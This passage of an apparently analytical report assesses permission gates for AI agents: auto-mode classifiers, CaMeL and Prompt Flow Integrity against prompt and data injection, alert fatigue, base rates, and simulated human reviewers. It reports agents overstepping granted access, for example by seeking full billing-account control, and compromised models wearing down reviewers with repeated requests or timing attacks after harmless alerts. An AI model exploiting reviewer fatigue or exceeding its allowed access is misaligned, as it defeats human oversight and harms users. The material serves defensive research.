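In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 without Anthropic's involvement. They wrote 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each request allowed the agent to change certain items but not very similar ones nearby, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name. The test involved no attacker. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe.

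Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe changes, or 81.0 per cent (95 per cent interval, 73.8 to 87.4). In 51 cases the classifier never saw the change, because it was an edit inside the project. The two measures of protection multiply as they do for human review:

$$\underbrace{\frac{91}{142}}_{\text{coverage } 64\%} \times \underbrace{\frac{27}{91}}_{\text{catch rate } 30\%} = \frac{27}{142} \approx 19\%$$

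The classifier also blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless changes it reviewed. The agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks.

Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side. A reviewer that can't read tool results should do worst in such cases. The simulated workplaces also kept important records in project files, which made the exemption for edits unusually harmful. A model judged which changes were unsafe, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, so a current version might do better.

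The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the testers' dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. A few weeks earlier, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told him that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that it can do little harm even if an attack succeeds.

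Later that month, the security researcher Rehberger published attacks that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. He cautions that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. But the attacks show that Trajectory Labs' result of zero doesn't hold in every case.

### Guarantees and error rates

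Prompt Flow Integrity and auto mode both ask the user less often, but they offer different kinds of assurance. If data is labelled and tracked correctly, a flow rule holds against every attack, including new ones. A classifier's error rate is measured on the attacks in a particular test, and attackers can use others. They can also try repeatedly. If a reviewer missed 7 per cent of attacks and each attempt were independent, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts got through.

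But the flow rule's guarantee covers only harm that starts with untrusted data. In one incident at Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. DataGuard's flow rule would not have required an alert if no outside text was involved.

The news task shows the opposite weakness. If an article contains an instruction to delete the user's files, the classifier can compare the deletion with the user's request and block it. If the article contains only a planted bad link, the classifier receives a request to email a news summary to Alice and a tool call that does that. It would probably allow the email because it can't see where the link came from. None of the tests above gives a separate error rate for this kind of data injection.

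Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, compared the two approaches on the 97 AgentDojo tasks. For each task, they generated calls the task needed and calls it didn't, including ones an attacker would want, and recorded which calls each defence would allow. Their main measure, leakage, is the share of unneeded calls a defence allows, weighted by harm. An unneeded read counts 1, while an irreversible action that affects money or other people counts 27.

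The table compares auto mode with CaMeL, the flow-control system that plans before reading any untrusted data, and with Permission Assistant, a research system in which a model judges each call. All three used Claude Sonnet 5 for their decisions.

| | Auto mode | CaMeL | Permission Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Benchmark attacks it would permit | 74 of 581 | 16 of 609 | 25 of 609 |
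| Legitimate calls refused | 1–3% | 32% | 5% |
| Fall in tasks completed | 3.4 points | 21.6 points | 11.3 points |

CaMeL left far less unneeded privilege open than auto mode, but refused about a third of the calls that should have been allowed for the tasks. If a product asked the user instead of refusing, many of those calls would become alerts. CaMeL still left some unneeded privilege open, partly because its guarantee covers where data came from and where it may go, and a call can satisfy those rules without being needed.

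Permission Assistant leaked about as little as CaMeL, so a model that judges each call doesn't have to be as permissive as auto mode, which Anthropic set to rarely interrupt work. However, Permission Assistant's error rate was measured on one set of calls and isn't guaranteed to hold for others.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to auto mode, which Anthropic built for coding, not for banking and travel. Sharma and colleagues also had to instruct the agent to propose each call, and they could score only the calls it made. The benchmark's own checks confirmed 27 per cent of the labels marking calls as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules.

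Between any two runs on identical inputs, auto mode's verdict differed on 4 to 5 per cent of calls, and CaMeL's on 2 to 3 per cent. CaMeL's verdicts vary because a model writes its plan. A reviewer's verdict on a borderline action can therefore depend partly on chance.

### Where manual review remains

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off their prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every action carefully. Its advice to review high-stakes changes by hand is consistent with the hired testers' poor catch rate, because someone who switches to manual review for one risky job expects danger and may see few prompts. But the switch helps only if the user reads those prompts.

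Some customers in Vorwerck's article already divide their work this way. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. With that setting, the agent could not have sent Alice the bad link on the classifier's approval alone.

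## Calculations that combine alert counts with human catch rates

None of the studies described so far had people use a design such as Prompt Flow Integrity and counted the attacks that got through. The benchmarks count alerts but assume how users would answer them, and the experiments measure how people answer alerts from other systems, so a rough estimate has to combine the two. All the results are illustrative, because the inputs come from different tasks, people and models. They are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting how many attacks would succeed.

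### A simple model

An alert design can block an attack without asking, raise an alert about it, or miss it. Write *B* for the number of attacks it blocks, *A* for the number that raise an alert, and *c(n)* for the catch rate once the user has already seen *n* alerts:

$$\text{harm avoided} = B + A \times c(n), \qquad c(n) \text{ falls as } n \text{ grows}$$

The formula treats all attacks as equally harmful and gives the user one chance to stop each. *B* doesn't depend on the user. A designer can therefore help by moving attacks from *A* to *B*, by explaining alerts better (which raises *c*), or by issuing fewer alerts (which lowers *n*).

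### AgentDojo with a 13.6 per cent catch rate

Kim and colleagues in effect set the catch rate to 100 per cent. Suppose instead that users catch 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, like Anthropic's hired testers. With GPT-4o and no alerts, attacks succeeded in 81.44 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. Every-call alerting blocks nothing by itself, so the share of tasks attacked is

$$81.44\% \times (1 - 0.136) \approx 70\%$$

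instead of the published zero.

IsolateGPT's published rate is 72.16 per cent, 9.28 points below the rate without alerts. If alerts accounted for that whole difference and users let 86.4 per cent of the flagged cases through, the rate would be 72.16 + 9.28 × 0.864, or about 80 per cent.

This estimate for Prompt Flow Integrity assumes that separating the two agents stops every prompt injection and that only data injection depends on the user. Data injection succeeded in 45.36 per cent of tasks without a defence, so it would still succeed in about 39 per cent (45.36 × 0.864).

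The same calculation with other catch rates gives these shares of tasks attacked. The 45.0 per cent rate comes from Hossain and colleagues' plainest alerts, and the 75.8 per cent rate comes from their most informative ones.

| Catch rate | Every-call alerting | IsolateGPT (rebuilt) | Prompt Flow Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4% | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| 13.6% | 70.4% | 80.2% | 39.2% |
| 45.0% | 44.8% | 77.3% | 24.9% |
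| 75.8% | 19.7% | 74.4% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 72.2% | 0% |

At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, Prompt Flow Integrity lowers the share of tasks attacked by 42.3 percentage points compared with no defence. Isolation accounts for 36.1 of those points and alerts for 6.2. Compared with every-call alerting, it lowers the share by 31.2 points, all from isolation, because the calculation assumes the same catch rate for both designs. A user of every-call alerting would have to catch about 52 per cent of attacks to be as safe as a user of Prompt Flow Integrity who catches 13.6 per cent.

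Isolation is worth less with a model that already resists prompt injection. These are the results for all four models that Kim and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, again with a 13.6 per cent catch rate:

| Model | Every-call alerting | Prompt Flow Integrity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 39.2% | 31.2 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.0% | 29.4% | 11.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.2% | 45.4% | 9.8 points |
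| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% | 33.0% | 0.9 points |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly every task that an attacker could disrupt was open to data injection, so blocking prompt injection protected almost none of them. Any benefit from Prompt Flow Integrity would therefore have to come mainly from better alerts. If its alerts raised users' catch rate to 75.8 per cent, the share of tasks attacked would fall to about 9 per cent, but nobody has tested whether they would raise it that far.

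The 39 per cent figure for GPT-4o is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the user never approves a prompt containing hidden instructions.

The 70 per cent figure for every-call alerting is also favourable. With GPT-4o, about 240 of the 609 prompt injection attempts succeeded, spread over 71 tasks, or 3.4 per task. A user with a 13.6 per cent chance of refusing each one would rarely refuse all of those in a task, so the share of tasks attacked would stay close to 81 per cent. However, an attack may need two dangerous calls, such as one to find a private file and one to send it, which gives a careful user two chances to stop it. A user who approves without reading will probably approve both.

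### When the fiftieth alert arrives

The table assumes the same catch rate for each design, which leaves out fatigue. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At the AgentDojo rates, the fiftieth alert comes after about 12 tasks with every-call alerting and about 34 with Prompt Flow Integrity:

$$\frac{50}{4.11} \approx 12 \qquad\qquad \frac{50}{1.49} \approx 34$$

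We can crudely assume that a user who gives the agent 40 such tasks in one sitting has a catch rate of 17 per cent until the fiftieth alert and 5 per cent afterwards, and that attacks are spread evenly. With every-call alerting, the user's average catch rate is then 8.7 per cent and attacks succeed in 74.4 per cent of tasks. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the figures are 15.1 and 38.5 per cent. Better attention accounts for only 2.9 points of the 35.9-point gap in attack success, and isolation accounts for the rest. Even if the user were worn out from the start with every-call alerting and never tired with Prompt Flow Integrity, attention would account for only 5.4 points of a 39.7-point gap.

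The benefit also depends on how many tasks someone runs in one sitting. Ten tasks produce 41 alerts with one design and 15 with the other, both short of the fiftieth alert. With either design, someone who runs several hundred tasks without a break spends nearly all of that time beyond the fiftieth. Under these assumptions, a 64 per cent cut delays the loss of attention by about 21 tasks. If attention recovers overnight, as it partly did in Vance and colleagues' experiment, that delay could let many people finish their working day before their attention drops.

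If fatigue caused only part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, fewer alerts would help even less than this.

### Fewer alerts at lower coverage

If fatigue explains the whole fall in the catch rate, a design that kept the rate at 17 per cent would need to cover only 29 per cent of attacks (5 divided by 17) to stop as many as a design that covered every attack but had a catch rate of 5 per cent.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for selective alerts in coding agents. It treats human attention as a budget to allocate. In its model of a reviewer who tires, safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to the reviewer.

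A small calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose a design picks a share *e* of actions at random for review, and the catch rate falls in a straight line from *c₀* with almost no alerts to *c₀(1 − f)* with an alert on every action. The share of attacks stopped is

$$S(e) = e \times c_0(1 - f e), \qquad \text{which peaks at } e = \frac{1}{2f}$$

The peak lies below full review only if *f* is more than one half, meaning that full review cuts the user's catch rate by more than half. A fall from 17 to 5 per cent gives *f* = 0.71, so the best share to review is also about 71 per cent. But leaving out alerts at random gains little, because users would stop 6 per cent of attacks instead of 5. Fewer alerts make a large difference only if the design is good at picking out the dangerous actions.

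### Why most alerts are false alarms

Even well-chosen alerts can include very few real dangers when the danger is rare. How common the danger is overall is called the base rate, and people often neglect it when they judge a warning, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because false positives from the many healthy people far outnumber the true positives.

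Axelsson then considers software that looks for intruders on a small computer network. The network produces about 100,000 events a day, and two of these are intrusions. If the software catches both and raises one false alarm a day, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises 100 false alarms a day, it is wrong about only one harmless event in a thousand, but only 2 per cent of its alarms are real. At that rate, he writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

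That remark about people was partly a guess, because Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. The paper relied instead on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false.

The same formula applies to an agent's alerts. Write *h* for the share of calls that are dangerous, *d* for the share of dangerous calls that raise an alert, and *q* for the share of harmless calls that do:

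$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{h\,d}{h\,d + (1-h)\,q}$$

Every-call alerting has *d* = *q* = 1, so its alerts are right exactly as often as calls are dangerous. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous, and compare designs that all raise an alert for each of the ten:

| Alerts per 10,000 calls | Reduction | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3,600 | 64% | 0.28% |
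| 100 | 99% | 10% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 50% |

A 64 per cent cut takes the user from one real danger in 1,000 alerts to one in 360, but the user will still approve hundreds of harmless requests between dangerous ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared analysts who faced 50 per cent false alarms with others who faced 86 per cent. Even in the 86 per cent group, 14 per cent of alarms were real, 50 times the share in the 64 per cent row. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study faced unsafe requests half the time, as in the bottom row.

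A design can reach that row only if something other than the user, such as an automated reviewer, settles nearly every request.

The table overstates the share of Prompt Flow Integrity's alerts that concern a real danger, because it assumes that all ten dangers still raise alerts. Suppose six of the ten are prompt injections, two are data injections and two are the agent's own mistakes. Isolation would block the six prompt injections without an alert, and the flow rules don't cover the agent's mistakes. Only the two data injections would then raise alerts, so 0.06 per cent of the 3,600 alerts would concern a real danger, a smaller share than with every-call alerting. The user is much safer because of the six blocked attacks, but has even less reason to expect that the next alert matters.

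### When reading an alert is worth the time

Whether a user should bother to read depends on the base rate and on what an attack would cost. If reading takes time *t*, a careful reader catches a share *c* of dangers, and *p* is the share of alerts that are right, then reading saves time on average only if

$$\text{loss from one attack} > \frac{t}{p\,c}$$

Hossain and colleagues' most informative alert took people about 33 seconds and had a catch rate of 75.8 per cent. If one alert in 1,000 is dangerous, reading them all is worthwhile when the user would lose more than about 12 hours of work to an attack. If one in 360 is dangerous, the threshold is a little over 4 hours. A developer whose files are backed up might reasonably approve everything, while one whose agent can reach a customer database should read the alerts. However, the calculation treats all alerts alike, and a user who can tell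 at a glance that a command only lists files can save the reading time for other requests.

### What better models do to the base rate

Newer models resist more attacks, which makes dangerous requests rarer. A model that resisted nearly every prompt injection, as Anthropic's latest models did in the Trajectory Labs test, would eliminate nearly all of the six dangerous requests in the example.

With the better model, four calls in 10,000 would still be dangerous, and if every call triggered an alert, 0.04 per cent of alerts would be correct. Users might then pay less attention to the four dangerous calls, but they would still be better off overall. At a 13.6 per cent catch rate, 8.6 of the original ten dangerous calls got through, whereas four would get through with the better model if users caught none.

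But the remaining four, the data injections and the agent's own mistakes, are harder for a person to recognise than a command to delete everything. A catch rate from tests with clearly dangerous commands could therefore overstate how many of these four people would catch.

The base rate also doesn't stay fixed when an attacker can choose the moment. Axelsson mentions old advice to burglars to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Attackers could try the same thing if they can make an agent raise many harmless requests before the harmful one. A low average attack success rate also gives little protection against someone who has found an attack that works, as Rehberger did with Opus 5.

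### Attention as a shared resource

The calculations so far assume that one designer chooses the number of alerts, but software from several companies may interrupt the same person. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, describe attention as a scarce resource that all of these programs draw on. Each needless alert therefore creates a negative externality, a harm to someone other than the person who caused it, because users become less attentive to everyone else's alerts. Their "lump-of-attention" model builds on this by treating a user's attention as a limited stock.

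The simple model gives a rough size for that cost. Let *hᵢ* be the chance that a particular request is dangerous, *c* the current catch rate, *k* the amount by which one more alert lowers the catch rate afterwards, and *D* the expected number of dangerous alerts still to come. The extra alert makes the user safer only if

$$h_i \times c > k \times D$$

If fatigue explains the whole fall from 17 to 5 per cent over 50 alerts, *k* is about 0.0024. If 50 more alerts are to come and one in 1,000 is dangerous, *D* is 0.05. The alert is worth raising only if the request has at least a 7 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. The average call in the earlier example, at 10 in 10,000, is just above that threshold. A request to list the files in a folder is almost certainly below it, so asking about it would make the user slightly less safe even if answering took no time.

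A toolmaker has little reason to do this calculation. If its confirmation message prevents an accident, the company gets the credit, and if the user approves an action that causes one, the company can point out that it asked. Most of *D* also concerns other companies' tools. The agent's maker has more reason to do the calculation, because it is responsible for most of the alerts its users see and loses customers if there are too many. But when an agent connects to dozens of outside tools, each with its own confirmation, no single company bears all the consequences.

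Böhme and Grossklags discuss a Pigovian tax on attention. A Pigovian tax, such as a pollution tax, charges people for the harm they do to others so that they take it into account. The right tax would be hard to set because it depends on *k*, which no experiment has measured cleanly. An agent's maker could approximate the tax by limiting each outside tool to a fixed number of alerts per day, so that toolmakers would have to save them for requests that matter.

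### Simulated approval thresholds

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) includes a reviewer who tires in a fuller simulation, with 13 tasks and 12 tools. A monitor, which is ordinary code, first blocks any tool call that the user's request doesn't allow. The remaining calls are scored from 0 to 10 for potential severity, and those that score high enough go to the simulated reviewer for approval. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, and running a shell command 8. The threshold for review is stricter once the agent has read untrusted data.

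The simulated reviewer catches a dangerous request with probability

$$0.9 \times \max(0.3,\; 1 - 0.3L) \times 0.93^{k}$$

Here *L* is the average number of approvals requested per harmless task, and *k* now counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the same task. The *L* term represents general fatigue, and the *k* term represents the user being worn down by repeated requests.

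In the main test of thresholds, Aljumaily and colleagues raised the approval threshold from 8 to 10, but any call scoring 3 or more still needed approval after the agent had read untrusted data. Approvals per harmless task fell by about a third, from 0.56 to 0.38, and average harm from a fully compromised model went from 0.21 to 0.19 on the same 0 to 10 scale. The higher threshold did not reduce safety, because the monitor had already blocked the severe attacks that those approvals were meant to catch.

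The 0.02 drop in harm is too small to show that fewer alerts help. The paper reports harm of 0.21, 0.24 and 0.26 in different runs of what appears to be the same setting.

Raising the threshold after untrusted data from 3 to 5 had the opposite result. From the same starting point of 0.56 approvals per task, it saved only 0.09, half as many as the other change, but harm rose from 0.21 to 0.69, the level with no human review. The attacks that get past the monitor are mostly mild, such as writing a false report to a file the agent may edit, and a threshold of 5 lets them all through.

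Aljumaily and colleagues warn that the reviewer, the severity scale and the failures of data tracking are "assumptions, not measurements". The assumed reviewer has a far higher catch rate than Anthropic's testers. At 0.56 approvals per task, the formula gives a catch rate of 75 per cent for a first request. At AgentDojo's 4.11 alerts per task, the rate falls to its minimum of 27 per cent, which is still twice the testers' rate.

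The formula also assumes much more fatigue than the earlier calculation did. It gives Prompt Flow Integrity, with 1.49 alerts per task, a catch rate of 50 per cent. Applied to the AgentDojo attack rates, it leaves 59 per cent of tasks attacked with every-call alerting and 23 per cent with Prompt Flow Integrity. Attention then accounts for more than a quarter of the difference between the two designs, compared with about a twelfth in the 40-task example. The value of cutting alerts therefore depends heavily on how fast catch rates fall as alerts increase, which nobody has measured for these designs.

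The same paper gives a good reason to be cautious about assumed curves. Its simulation also assumed that a model becomes steadily more likely to obey as attacks get stronger. The researchers rejected this assumption after testing it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which obeyed one medium-strength attack half the time and the strongest attacks hardly ever. They did not run a similar test of the reviewer.

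Without the monitor, a compromised model could keep asking until the simulated person made a mistake, and it achieved a severe action in every run. This result depends less on the exact curve, since turning off both kinds of fatigue lowered the rate only to 92.6 per cent. If each decision is independent, someone who misses one dangerous request in ten has about a 93 per cent chance of approving at least one of 25. At the testers' miss rate, two requests would give a 98 per cent chance.

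Aljumaily and colleagues limit this with an approval budget, under which the software automatically refuses all further requests after a fixed number in one task. With no monitor and a budget of two requests, severe actions fell from 100 to 37.4 per cent of runs, and the agent completed almost as many harmless tasks as before. A budget of one lowered severe actions to 17.3 per cent but reduced task completion by about 4 points. Adding the monitor brought severe actions to zero with or without a budget.
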